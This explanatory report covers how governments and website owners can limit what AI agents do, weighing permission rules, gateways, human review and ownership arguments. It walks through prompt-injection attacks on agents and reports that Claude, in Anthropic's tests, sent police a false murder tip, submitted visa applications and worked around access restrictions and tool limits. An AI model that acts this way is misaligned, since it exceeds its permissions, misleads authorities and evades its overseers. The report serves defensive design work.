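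Progent did worse when Yu and colleagues ran it with a smaller model. Of the 16 successful attacks, 12 involved two requests to pay a bill, one of which included the words "like last month". The user hadn't named an account, so rules based on the request couldn't specify the recipient. NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts named by the user or already in the payment history. Yu and colleagues were testing a competitor's system, although they used its public code and the same tasks.

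The most direct evidence that fixed rules work even when the model is misled comes from counting the harmful calls it attempts and how many are refused. The agent sent a call with the attacker's account or password in 183 of 432 attacked runs at the simulated bank, and NOMOS refused such calls in all 183. Yu and colleagues then replaced the agent's model, Google's Gemma, with Meta's Llama and kept the rules unchanged. The new model also tried to pay the attacker in about 41% of runs, and the rules refused every attempt.

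Fixed rules also help when nobody is attacking and the model makes mistakes. On a simulated airline help desk without the rules, Gemma broke the airline's policy in 66.3% of the changes it made to bookings, most often by acting without the customer's confirmation. With the rules, the figure was 2.6%, and the agent made a third as many changes but completed at least as many tasks. The 66.3% figure falls to 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy, in which a single "yes" can cover several changes.

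The Slack result shows how much legitimate work a rule can block in the wrong setting. Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it has to look up, such as summarising an article a colleague posted. An attacker's instruction also sends the agent to a link or person the user never named, so a rule against unnamed targets blocks both the attack and the legitimate request. A benefits agent could work under this rule if the woman typed her new address, but not if she asked it to take the address from her landlord's email.

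These results come from benchmarks, mostly with models that are now old or small. Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves and revised the bank's policy once after it blocked harmless tasks. Their company has published the rules but hasn't released the software. Fewer attacks may succeed against a newer model, but the rules would still block the same calls.

### Instructions without a check

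Microsoft tested how well a model follows safety rules that exist only in its instructions. It used 45 hostile prompts and 15 valid ones, and reported a policy-violation rate of 26.67%. That rate could mean 12 of the 45 hostile prompts or 16 of all 60. The first reading fits Microsoft's statement that more than one in four hostile scenarios succeeded, but the announcement doesn't give the count or name the model.

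The test was small and internal, and Microsoft used it to introduce its own toolkit for checking tool calls. It is reasonable evidence that instructions alone aren't enough, but a poor estimate of how often they fail. A well-chosen attack can make them fail much more often. When Palumbo and colleagues told an agent not to leak secrets, it emailed top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials, but in none of the trials with FORGE's rules.

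### OpenPort

In *OpenPort Protocol*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that a tool owner could run in front of its own systems. They assume that agents will sometimes choose the wrong tool, repeat a call or follow hostile instructions, so by default the gateway saves any requested change as a draft. If the woman's agent asked to change her address, her record would stay the same until someone at the agency approved the draft.

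Before saving a draft, the gateway checks the caller's credential, network address, rate limit and permissions, in that order. It then applies the owner's other rules and confirms that the record belongs to a part of the system the caller may use. The catalogue lists only the tools the caller may use at that moment.

The owner can let a tool act without review for a limited period. The owner can also require the agent to request a preview before a risky action. The gateway works out what the change would do and returns a hash of the request and its effects. The agent's final request must match that hash, so it can't preview one address and submit another. An optional check blocks the request if the record has changed since the preview.

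Refusals use a fixed set of codes. A client that receives `agent.rate_limited` should wait, while one that receives `agent.policy_denied` should tell a person instead of trying again. Fixed codes make an agent's next step more predictable than a free-text explanation would. They also reveal less to a hostile agent, because they must not contain secrets or internal identifiers.

The gateway must log every decision on an authenticated request, including refusals and failures, with the decision's code and details such as the key used. It must also stop accepting a key as soon as it is revoked. If an agent repeats a request because it never received the reply, a unique identifier attached to the request keeps the gateway from carrying it out twice.

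OpenPort is a good design for a public agency because it works with any company's model and needs little from the client. But its evaluation mainly tests whether the software follows the specification, so the results aren't comparable with AgentDojo's. Zhu and colleagues state that OpenPort offers no protection from a malicious administrator who controls the gateway. If the state owns the gateway, citizens need some other protection from the officials who run it.

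### What the owner can enforce alone

Most systems tested on AgentDojo use information from the client, such as the user's request. A benefits agency that owns only its server would have to work without that information.

| Rule | Can the agency enforce it alone? | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Callers may change only claims they have rights over | Yes | The token and the agency's records |
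| A second change within 30 days needs a caseworker | Yes | The agency's records |
| Every change begins as a draft | Yes | The call |
| The new address must be one the user typed | No | The conversation |
| The agent may use only the tools its task requires | No | The user's request and the agent's other tools |
| Income data may not leave in an email | No | What the agent did with the data afterwards |

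A bank could enforce only part of NOMOS's rule for payments on its own. It can check whether it has paid an account before, but only the client knows which new accounts the user named. Without the client's help, the bank would have to refuse every payment to a new account or review it some other way. The 0% attack rate therefore doesn't show what a bank, or a benefits agency, could achieve from its server.

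Tracking where data came from requires even more cooperation. FORGE adds software to the agent system at each point where the system calls a model or a tool. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that the rules will hold, but only if this software intercepts every relevant action and accurately records what led to it. If the software records too many connections, FORGE blocks harmless actions, and if it misses one, FORGE may allow a leak.

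*ChainCaps* (2026) proposes limits that stay attached to data as it moves between tools. The agency could mark the woman's income as something her agent may show her but not email. This would work only if the software running the agent kept and enforced the mark, and each tool came with an accurate description of where it could send data. Metere's signed statements from servers also depend on the client.

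A government could require vendors to build such checks, but the agency couldn't confirm from an incoming call that the app had applied them.

### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Suppose the agency lets advisers at housing charities use agents to look up claims, with a limit of 50 records an hour for each agent. A large charity has 200 agents. An attacker plants an instruction in a document that they all read, and each begins copying 40 records an hour. Together they take:

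200 agents × 40 records = 8,000 records an hour

No agent breaks the rule, because it would have allowed 10,000. If the agency held 90,000 claims, the attacker would have them all in under twelve hours. Each agent's log would look like a busy adviser's. The person who stole photographs in Estonia exploited the same weakness.

Permitted payments can also add up. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the user only asked a question, but an injected instruction led the agent to send four payments of $10,000 each. NOMOS allowed all four because the recipient was already in the payment history. The benchmark counted the attack as a failure because the money hadn't reached the attacker, but $40,000 would still have left the user's account.

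A different problem arises when the steps that cause harm are split between two servers. Suppose the woman moved to get away from a former partner, who is still in her email contacts. He emails her about an undelivered parcel, with a hidden instruction to reply with her current address. Her agent calls `view_claim`, and the agency's server returns her address, as it should when she asks about her own claim. The agent then uses her email provider's server to reply to a known contact, which is also normal. Neither server receives enough information to detect the attack.

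*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a rule for such cases. Software outside the agent keeps a history of each session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a confidential record and then emailing someone. The paper includes a proof that if every harmful outcome requires a pair of actions, and all those pairs are forbidden, no sequence of permitted actions can cause such an outcome.

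But the software must observe both actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about rules that link several calls. A government gateway would observe the request for the address but not the email, because a private company runs the email server. The client observes both, and its vendor could forbid the combination, but that would also stop the woman from sending her new address to her sister. In April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit couldn't yet detect when separately permitted calls formed a harmful sequence, although the company planned to add this.

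### A well-formed request that is false

A request can also meet every rule and still contain false information. Suppose the woman moved on 21 May, but her agent gives the date as 21 March. The date is in the right format and isn't in the future, the claim is hers, and the address exists. The agency accepts the change and pays two months of housing benefit for a flat she hadn't yet moved into.

The agency could compare the date with another source, such as a landlord's record of the tenancy. This check works only if the people who might benefit from a false date can't write to that source. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their payment rule. An attacker could send the user a small sum, which would put the attacker in the payment history and make them a permitted recipient. AgentDojo's attackers can't create payment records, so the benchmark didn't test this attack.

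### Shared totals

The simplest defence against the 200 agents is a limit on the whole charity, perhaps 2,000 records an hour. The attack would reach that limit in 15 minutes, locking out the charity's honest advisers for the remaining 45 minutes, including any who were with a client. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that "whoever calls first wins", because a budget limits how many calls happen but not which ones.

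Dividing the total would keep one agent from using up another's share, but 2,000 records among 200 agents is only ten each, too few for a busy adviser. *Concordat* (2026) divides a budget only when one agent hands work to another, and subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's so that they can't use the same allowance twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing over a negative one.

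A shared total also requires the agency to know which agents belong together. An attacker who used agents from 50 charities would stay under every charity's limit. The agency could add a national total, but reaching it would lock out everyone.

### Delays

A check that can only allow or refuse an action must do so immediately, often before it is clear what the user wanted. *Kairos* (2026) argues that such a check must therefore let some attacks through or block some legitimate work, and proposes holding an action until more evidence is available. The agency could accept the woman's request but wait a day before changing the address, and send a message to the phone number it already has. An email provider could hold the reply to her former partner for ten minutes so that she has a chance to cancel it.

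Delays work better for changing records than for reading them. An adviser can't do much with a record that arrives tomorrow, and the agency can't take back a record once it has been released. The facts may change during the wait, which is why OpenPort has an optional check on whether the record has changed. If the server refuses a held action, it must tell the agent, which may otherwise carry on as if the action had succeeded.

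### Human review

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review an agent's requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

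The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the call's exact inputs reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth group's screen contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, and that group approved 24.2%.

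More information clearly helped, but the apparent benefit of linking the steps could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. People using the linked screen approved 85.8% of legitimate requests, compared with 91.7% for those with the ordinary prompt, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

Real reviewers might do worse, because far fewer than half of the requests would be attacks, and people stop looking closely when nearly everything is fine. The linked screen also depends on software that follows the agent's files from step to step. A caseworker at the benefits agency would see the details of the call and the woman's record, but not her conversation or the email that supplied the address.

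Review also takes a lot of staff time. If agents sent the agency 10,000 changes a day and each took 33 seconds to review, staff would spend about 92 hours a day on them and might still approve many of the harmful ones. The agency would do better to have staff review only a small share, such as changes of bank account and second changes of address, and give them time to phone the claimant.

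## When agents use public websites instead

On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, although it had no information about the case. It used the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police set up to collect tips from the public, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The permissions, limits and logs on a government's MCP server don't apply to an agent that fills in a web form instead.

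### The false tip in Philadelphia

The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was running in an automated test that had it invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. The company's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions" in general. One of the selected pages described an unsolved homicide and had a tip form.

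ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Claude as writing, "I may have information regarding this case." Claude asked the police to get in touch and said it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer.

The tip stayed in the website's records, marked as spam. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and they then found it by searching those records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had discovered the incident only in late September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

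Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains Claude. The company attributes most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That doesn't describe the Philadelphia tip very well, because Anthropic had forgotten to include a restriction. Training against persistence might therefore not prevent a similar mistake. The internet ban also covers only evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that some of the actions happened during the company's everyday internal use.

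Anthropic could have enforced a rule outside the model by having the test software let Claude read pages but block every form submission. This would also have disabled some harmless search boxes, since many websites send searches as form submissions. But it would have stopped the tip regardless of how Claude understood its instructions.

### Visa applications and restricted data

The State Department had a similar problem. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports, citing an official, that a Claude model submitted one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 more in August through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic reported the applications on 8 October, more than four months after the first.

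Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four kinds:

- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages.

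Some of these cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Claude tried to use property-map tools and other government services without authorization or payment.

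Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, and the known facts support that. But the company had little to do with the outcome in Philadelphia, where the spam label kept the tip from investigators long before Anthropic noticed it.

The White House responded by telling all AI companies that they must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi and colleagues point out that it did not say how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. Prompt reports would help a website's owner find false submissions, but a company can report only what it has noticed, so the new rule would not have shortened the two months between the tip and Anthropic's discovery of it.

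### What the police could have known

A web server receives much less information than the benefits agency's MCP server does. When a visitor submits a form, the server gets the contents, the time, a network address and a line of text in which the browser describes itself. It gets no token showing whose authority the visitor is acting on, and the software can put anything in the line of text. If Claude's browser presented itself as an ordinary copy of Chrome, the police could not have proved otherwise from the request alone.

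The network address might have helped to distinguish agents from human witnesses, because agents often run in commercial data centres and reports from murder witnesses rarely come from there. But some people route their traffic through these centres to hide their location, and a frightened witness has more reason than most to do so.

A police officer who read the message and knew the page might also have noticed that Claude's tip was vague and referred to a description that didn't exist. It isn't clear from news reports why the tip ended up as spam. If the reason was its vagueness, a model that invented a car, a time and a name could have produced a more convincing false tip. No rule about the form of a request can establish whether its contents are true, just as no such rule can catch a wrong moving date in a benefits claim.

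An official MCP server for tips would not have changed any of this. Even if the server had required a token, logged the vendor's name and limited each caller to one tip a day, Claude would still have found the web form, because its task was to try things on web pages. To make agents use the server, the police would have had to block them from the form while keeping it open to witnesses.

### How often agents use general-purpose tools

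A general-purpose tool, such as a browser, reaches many systems, while a narrow tool is built for one task. Stein has the best figures on how common general-purpose tools are. He searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. He removed documentation, unrelated code and servers that nobody had starred, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. He then used a language model to classify each tool by whether it reads, analyses or changes something, and each server by whether it is narrow or general-purpose. He had download figures for about a fifth of the servers, taken from two large public code libraries.

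Action tools (those that change something) rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and most of that rise came from software that controls a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% over the same period. Their share of published servers stayed at around a fifth, so users were choosing them more often.

Stein also found that 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that let agents act. By contrast, 95% of downloads of reading tools were limited to narrow uses, such as getting data from one API. Agents therefore seem to do much of their reading through tools that an owner can restrict, and take many of their consequential actions through tools that the owner can't.

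The owner of a browser tool doesn't own the sites the tool opens. Microsoft publishes Playwright, a popular server that lets an agent click and type on web pages. Microsoft could add a rule to Playwright that blocked government forms, but the police could not. If a government published its own browser server with such a rule, people could install a different one.

These figures are based on downloads rather than calls, and Stein treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs Playwright only to take screenshots therefore adds to the 94%, because the server also includes tools for clicking and typing. That figure describes what the downloaded tools can do more than what agents did with them.

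The split between narrow and general-purpose tools is also uncertain, since human reviewers agreed with the model's label only 72% of the time. If the model made the same errors throughout, they would distort the share of general-purpose tools more than the change in that share over time. But the share changed by only nine percentage points, and it includes software that runs code as well as browsers.

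The study doesn't cover private tools, servers that run remotely (including the French government's), or the browsers that AI companies build into their own apps. Most members of the public who send an agent to a government website will probably use a built-in browser, because they won't install anything from a code library. The study therefore can't show how many of the agents that reach a public service come through the service's website.

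### What a website's owner can do

The owner of a public website can respond to agents in several ways, and each affects people as well as software.

| Response | Does it need the vendor's cooperation? | Effect on an agent that imitates a person | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | No | The agent gets in if the user logs in for it or gives it a password | Anonymous visitors, and people who struggle with passwords and codes |
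| Proof of identity | No | The check confirms who owns the account, but not who is operating the browser | People without a passport, a smartphone or a digital identity |
| Signed agent identifier | Yes | None, because the agent doesn't sign | Few people, unless the site treats unsigned visitors worse |
| Rate limit | No | It slows many requests from one source | People who share a connection, for instance in a library |
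| Blocking | No, but it works best on agents that identify themselves | The site has to guess from the visitor's behaviour | People whose assistive software behaves like an agent |
| An easier official tool | Yes, because the app must support it | None, if the agent keeps to the website | Nobody, as long as the website stays open |

The measures that need no cooperation burden people the most, while those that burden people little depend on vendors and don't stop an agent that passes for a human visitor.

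### Login and proof of identity

A login page would probably have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because Anthropic had told Claude not to log in or create accounts. It would also have stopped some real tips. Police accept anonymous tips because witnesses fear revenge, and a witness who has to create an account may keep quiet.

Login suits a benefits agency better, because the agency needs to know whose claim it is changing. But suppose the woman who moved to 14 Mill Lane logs in to the agency's website and then lets an agent take over the browser. She is still logged in, so the website treats everything the agent does as hers. The agent can do anything she can, including closing her claim, whereas an MCP token could have limited it to changing her address. Banks had the same problem with budgeting apps that logged in with customers' passwords.

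Websites often use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but many models can now solve them. The classification of agent tools that Stein borrowed from the US government includes a category for tools that handle logins and CAPTCHAs. The puzzles still keep out some people, because a blind person can't pick out the traffic lights in a photograph, and someone who is also deaf can't use the audio version.

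A stricter check requires proof of identity, such as a passport scan and a live picture of the person's face. If the agency did this only when she opened the account, it couldn't tell her later visits from her agent's. It would do better to ask again just before an important change, on a device that the agent doesn't control. For example, it could send the new address to her phone and require her to approve it there with a fingerprint. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require this kind of human authentication for large transfers and legal registrations.

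This wouldn't need the vendor's help, and it would stop an agent that imitated her perfectly in the browser, unless it also had control of her phone. But some claimants have no smartphone or current passport, and they are often the people who most need the benefit. Others can't hold a phone steady or use a fingerprint reader. The agency would have to let them confirm by phone call or in person, and pay staff to handle those confirmations.

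### Signed agent identifiers

An agent could also tell the website what it is, but the older conventions for this are weak. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that asks automated visitors to keep away from certain pages, but according to the standard that defines it, the file doesn't control access. Browsers also send a line of text describing themselves, but anyone can copy it.

A signature is harder to fake. Under Web Bot Auth, a vendor publishes a public key at its own web address. Its agent signs each request with the matching secret key, and the signature covers the site's address and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Someone who copied a signed request couldn't reuse the signature on another site, or on the same site after it expired.

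In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the method for signing web requests that Web Bot Auth builds on. It formed a working group in 2025 to adapt the method for bots and agents, and OpenAI began signing the requests of ChatGPT's agent that year. The US standards agency, NIST, started its own work on agent identity in early 2026. Web Bot Auth identifies the company that operates an agent, but not the person who sent it or what that person allowed. Estonia's planned agent codes are meant to provide that information.

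Even so, signed requests from Anthropic's test software would have helped in Philadelphia. The police could have sent every signed tip to a separate queue, or searched their records for Anthropic's signature as soon as they heard about a problem. They would have had to decide what to do with that queue, because a real witness might ask an agent to send in a tip.

Signing is harder for an agent that runs in the user's own browser, because its requests come from the user's laptop. If the vendor put the same secret key on every customer's laptop, somebody would probably extract it. The vendor could give each copy of the agent its own key, but would then have to track millions of keys and cancel the stolen ones.

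Vendors also need a reason to sign. If websites use signatures mainly to turn agents away, a vendor that signs loses customers to one that doesn't. A government could offer signed agents a benefit, such as a higher rate limit or access to forms that unsigned software can't use. It could also require signatures by law, though that would reach the large companies but not a person who runs an open model at home.

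### Rate limits and blocking

A rate limit would have made no difference in either of the known cases. The police received one tip, and the State Department handles millions of visa applications a year, so 19 in a month is fewer than a busy travel agent might send. Limits are more useful against large volumes of requests. Stein warns that agents with tools for clicking and making phone calls could overwhelm government websites and emergency lines built for people.

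Owners often set limits by network address, which can penalise people who have no connection of their own. Everyone in a public library or a homeless shelter may share one address. If the benefits agency allowed ten forms an hour from each address, the eleventh person in the library would have to wait, while an attacker with thousands of addresses could still submit tens of thousands of forms an hour.

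A site can easily block all agents if they identify themselves. If they don't, it has to guess which visitors are agents, usually from how they behave. An agent might fill in a form in two seconds, never move the mouse, or jump straight from one field to the next, but so might a person who uses assistive software. Blind people generally move around a page with a keyboard, and a screen reader takes them directly to the next field. Someone who can't use their hands may dictate to a program that clicks for them. An agent can easily add pauses and mouse movements to avoid being blocked, but disabled users can't make their software imitate a person moving a mouse by hand.

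Changing the page to confuse agents has the same problem. Many agents, including those that use Playwright, navigate a page through its accessibility tree, a structured list of its buttons and fields that browsers provide for screen readers. If the agency removed the labels, those agents would have more difficulty, but most could use screenshots instead, which blind claimants couldn't do.

Some disabled people will also want to use agents themselves. For a person who can't manage a forty-page benefits form, an agent may be the first software that makes it possible. Blocking all agents would then stop that person from claiming independently. Unlike a shop, which loses a sale when it turns away a customer's agent, a public body has a duty to serve people who are entitled to its help.

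The case for blocking agents is even weaker when anyone may read the information. Journalists, researchers and archivists use automated software to copy government pages, and a block on agents can easily stop that software too. An agency could reasonably leave its pages open to all software and run checks only when someone submits a form. This would have let Claude read about the murder but made it harder to send the tip.

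### What the courts have decided

A website's owner can also go to court. In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer without authorization. The federal appeals court that covers California has treated public pages differently from private accounts. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), it found that copying profiles that anyone could view probably didn't break the law. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), it held that a company broke the law by continuing to enter users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had given permission.

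Amazon relied on the same distinction when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity got around a technical block within a day. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

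If courts accept the judge's reasoning, a public body such as a benefits agency could write to a vendor and forbid its agents to enter claimants' accounts, even with the claimants' permission. The agency would not have to detect every visit, because the threat of a lawsuit would persuade most large vendors to comply. But claimants who depend on agents would lose that help, and a court might expect a better reason for the ban from a public body than from a shop.

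The Philadelphia form was public, with no login to bypass. Filing a false police report is a crime in many places, but the law usually requires that the person filing it knew it was false. Nobody at Anthropic knew that Claude was sending one.

### Making the official tool easier to use

An owner can also try to draw agents away from the website by offering them a better tool. In the US government's trial, the official server was far quicker than an agent with a browser on the question where the fellows compared them. Vendors pay for every step their models take, so they have a reason to prefer the quicker route. The European Union followed a similar order in banking, restricting anonymous scraping only once banks had to offer an API.

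The tool has to do everything the website does, or agents will go back to the website for the rest. It also has to be easy to find. The benefits agency could put a notice on its web form telling agents where the official server is. However, such a notice resembles a prompt injection, because it is text on a page meant to change what a model does. Models trained to ignore instructions on web pages may ignore this one too. A standard label that the client's software reads before passing anything to the model would avoid the problem, but vendors would have to agree to make their software look for it.

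An agent may look for a way around even a good official tool when the tool refuses a request. Suppose the woman's agent asks the server for a second change of address within a month, and the server holds the request for a caseworker. An agent with the persistence that Anthropic found in Claude might try to make the same change on the agency's website. If the website doesn't hold such requests, the agency's rule only moves the agent to the route where the agency knows least about it.

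The agency can prevent this by applying the hold in the benefits database, so that it covers the server, the website and the staff who take phone calls. The woman would then have to wait for the caseworker even if she typed the second address herself. The wait would inconvenience someone who moved twice in a month, and the agency would impose it because it can't tell whether she or her software entered the address.

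## The arguments over who should own the layer

Few people would dispute that the benefits agency should own its database and set the rules for changing it. The disagreement is over who should own the other things an agent may pass through to reach the database, such as the MCP server, a gateway, a registry or a service that checks identities.

### Tool providers as enforcers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early argument for control through tools. Agents need other people's tools to do much of their work, so whoever runs a tool can refuse agents that lack certain safeguards, which gives the agents' makers a reason to add them. A bank, for example, might accept only agents with an identifier from a company it trusts. The identifier could link to an "agent card" that lists the model's safety test results, the other tools the agent can use and the people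 responsible for it. This would also put pressure on people who download a model and run it themselves, because their agents still need access to a bank even though no vendor monitors them.

Chan and colleagues' reasoning applies equally to a private bank and a public agency, and they did not argue that the state should run the tools. They pointed out that agents could avoid an API by using the website as a person would, but they expected the convenience of APIs to keep many users on them. That expectation was more convincing in 2024, when agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks, than it is now. They suggested that tool providers could require proof of human identity for high-risk actions.

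### Chan's argument for private provision

In a later essay for the research organisation GovAI, *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argued that companies will, without help, build most of the systems that agents rely on. His main premise is that companies build what makes customers choose their products. Customers prefer agents that they can control and that work with other services, so companies have good reason to offer narrow permissions, spending limits, undo buttons and common protocols. Website owners want to keep out harmful agents and let in useful ones.

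Chan found only one job that clearly needs a government. A company's agent may have to show a supplier an official ID. A contractor can write the protocol for this, but only the state can provide a way to check that the ID is genuine. He proposes that governments monitor whether private systems are secure, compatible and fair to all agents, and step in only if they find problems.

The premise about customers is weakest when an agent harms someone who isn't the vendor's customer. If the woman's assistant gives the agency a wrong address for her own claim, she may complain or switch to another app. If it changes her mother's claim, her mother has no account with the vendor and may never learn which app was responsible. The vendor still risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Anthropic changed its testing after the false tip in Philadelphia, but it took two months to notice the tip, and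 no customer had a reason to complain.

Chan accepts part of this point. He expects companies to do too little about systemic risks, such as a single injected instruction that hijacks the stock-ordering agents of many businesses at once. He notes that the United States created its Financial Stability Oversight Council only after the 2008 crisis. He thinks the case for government is stronger for systemic risks, but one wrong entry in the mother's record is not a systemic failure.

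This gap doesn't prove that the state must own the tools. A private bank will protect its account holders from other people's agents because the account holders are its customers. The mother has similar protection if the agency checks who has rights over her claim. The least protected person is someone with no connection to the vendor or the tool's owner, such as a neighbour whom an agent falsely names in a police tip. Public ownership of the tip form would help the neighbour only if the police checked the tip, and the neighbour would probably also need a right to compensation from the vendor.

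### The case for public ownership

The best-known proposal for public ownership comes from *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), which divides a government's technology into three layers with different owners. It recommends that governments rent computing power from the market and work with companies or open-source groups to develop identity systems, payment systems and APIs for individual tasks. But rules written as code, registries of agents, audits, appeals and off switches "must remain under public ownership", because they determine which agents may act and how people can contest a decision.

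Under this scheme, the `change_address` tool could be a joint project, while the state would own the rule that holds a second change within a month. In practice, both may be in the same program. An agency could let a contractor build and host that program, provided its own staff could change the rule without waiting for the contractor. Ilves and colleagues give ownership only a few sentences and leave AI safety, regulation and sovereignty outside their paper's scope, so the case for public ownership needs more support than they provide.

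One argument for public ownership is legal accountability. Different companies may supply the model, the app and the hosting, and each can blame another when a record is wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, calls this the "many hands" problem. An agency that runs its own server has no contractor to blame for a missing ownership check. But the law can hold an agency responsible for a service that a contractor runs. Accountability therefore requires public ownership only when the agency could not otherwise get the log or fix the check.

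Ownership also helps when an agency changes vendors. According to the Social Science Research Council's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025), OpenAI and Google now offer to run the whole agent on their own servers, including the steps that call tools and return the results to the model. Developers who use these services can't switch models without also replacing the agent software and tools around them. If the benefits agency had written its address rules into such a service, it would have to rewrite them for the next vendor, whereas it could keep using rules on its own server unchanged. A contract could offer similar protection if it gave the agency the code and the right to move it elsewhere.

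Another argument for public ownership is that a public owner may have less reason to favour one vendor's agent over another's. A company that runs a tool and also sells an agent may favour its own agent, perhaps with a higher rate limit. Chan thought it was not yet clear whether this would happen, but New America's *AI Agents and Memory* reports that companies already give their own agents privileged integrations. A benefits agency usually has no agent to sell, but some governments do offer their own, such as Ukraine's Diia.AI, which ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* describes. A ministry with its own agent might give it better access, so a public owner would still need a rule against favouritism.

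The most convincing reason for an agency to own its server is its authority over its records. If the law lets only the benefits agency change a benefit record, a private server would still have to send each change to the agency's systems, where the agency would have to check it. Running the server as well adds fairly little work. The US Digital Corps fellows also argued that the staff who maintain a dataset understand it best. Both points support an agency owning its own server, but they don't show that a government should own a national gateway or the protocol.

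Some advocates have a commercial interest in the outcome. The Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, which published *The Agentic State*, was founded by GovTech Campus Deutschland and the World Economic Forum to bring governments and industry together. *The Agentic State* predicts that contracts for AI agents could raise the share of public spending open to procurement from one-third to well over half. The centre therefore has reason to encourage governments to buy agents, but little reason to want public ownership of the off switches.

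*The Agentic Gov Protocol*, by chuycepeda, proposes credentials that would let an agent prove to a government whom it represents. The author has a clear interest in the proposal, since their company already issues credentials for 1.5 million people, and writes in the post, "In an AI agent rush, sell identity." Government agencies need a better way to identify agents, but a company that sells one is a poor judge of whether agencies should build their own.

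### Capacity and speed

Ilves and colleagues provide much of the evidence against relying on governments. They estimate that most governments are a decade away from matching good practice in companies, even leaving agents aside. US federal agencies spend 80% of their IT budget of more than $100 billion on maintaining old systems. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) write in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* that public bodies tend to supervise technology through separate compliance units and occasional approvals, whereas agents need continuous supervision.

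Leaving the tools to private companies doesn't remove this problem, because someone has to regulate the companies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. A server with two tools is a fairly small program, but it is harder to keep someone on duty who can recognise an attack at night and shut the tool down. An agency that can't staff this should probably not let agents change records yet, whoever owns the server.

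A related objection is that public procurement is too slow to keep up with the technology. Public budgets favour one-off projects, and tenders often specify outdated technology, while MCP changed substantially in July 2026 and will change again. But an owner can often change a rule much faster than it can replace software, as Brazil's central bank showed with its payment cap. An agency could buy software updates from a contractor and still set its own limits the same day.

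Legal safeguards do little about either objection. An independent auditor can find a missing check and recommend closing a tool, but can't supply the engineers to repair it.

### Surveillance through logs

As people give more tasks to agents, records of what the agents do increasingly show what their users do. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such records for unjustified surveillance. The benefits agency's log adds little to what the agency already has, since it needs the woman's address to pay her. But a national gateway's log could show that she asked about emergency housing on Monday, divorce on Wednesday and a tax debt on Friday.

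Private ownership offers limited privacy protection, because a government can demand a company's logs, and the vendor may also have the whole conversation. Statutory limits would offer better protection. A law could let the gateway count calls without keeping their contents, leave the detailed entries with each agency, and set a date for deleting them. Chan and colleagues suggest giving investigators identifiable records only when they show a compelling need or an outside adjudicator approves.

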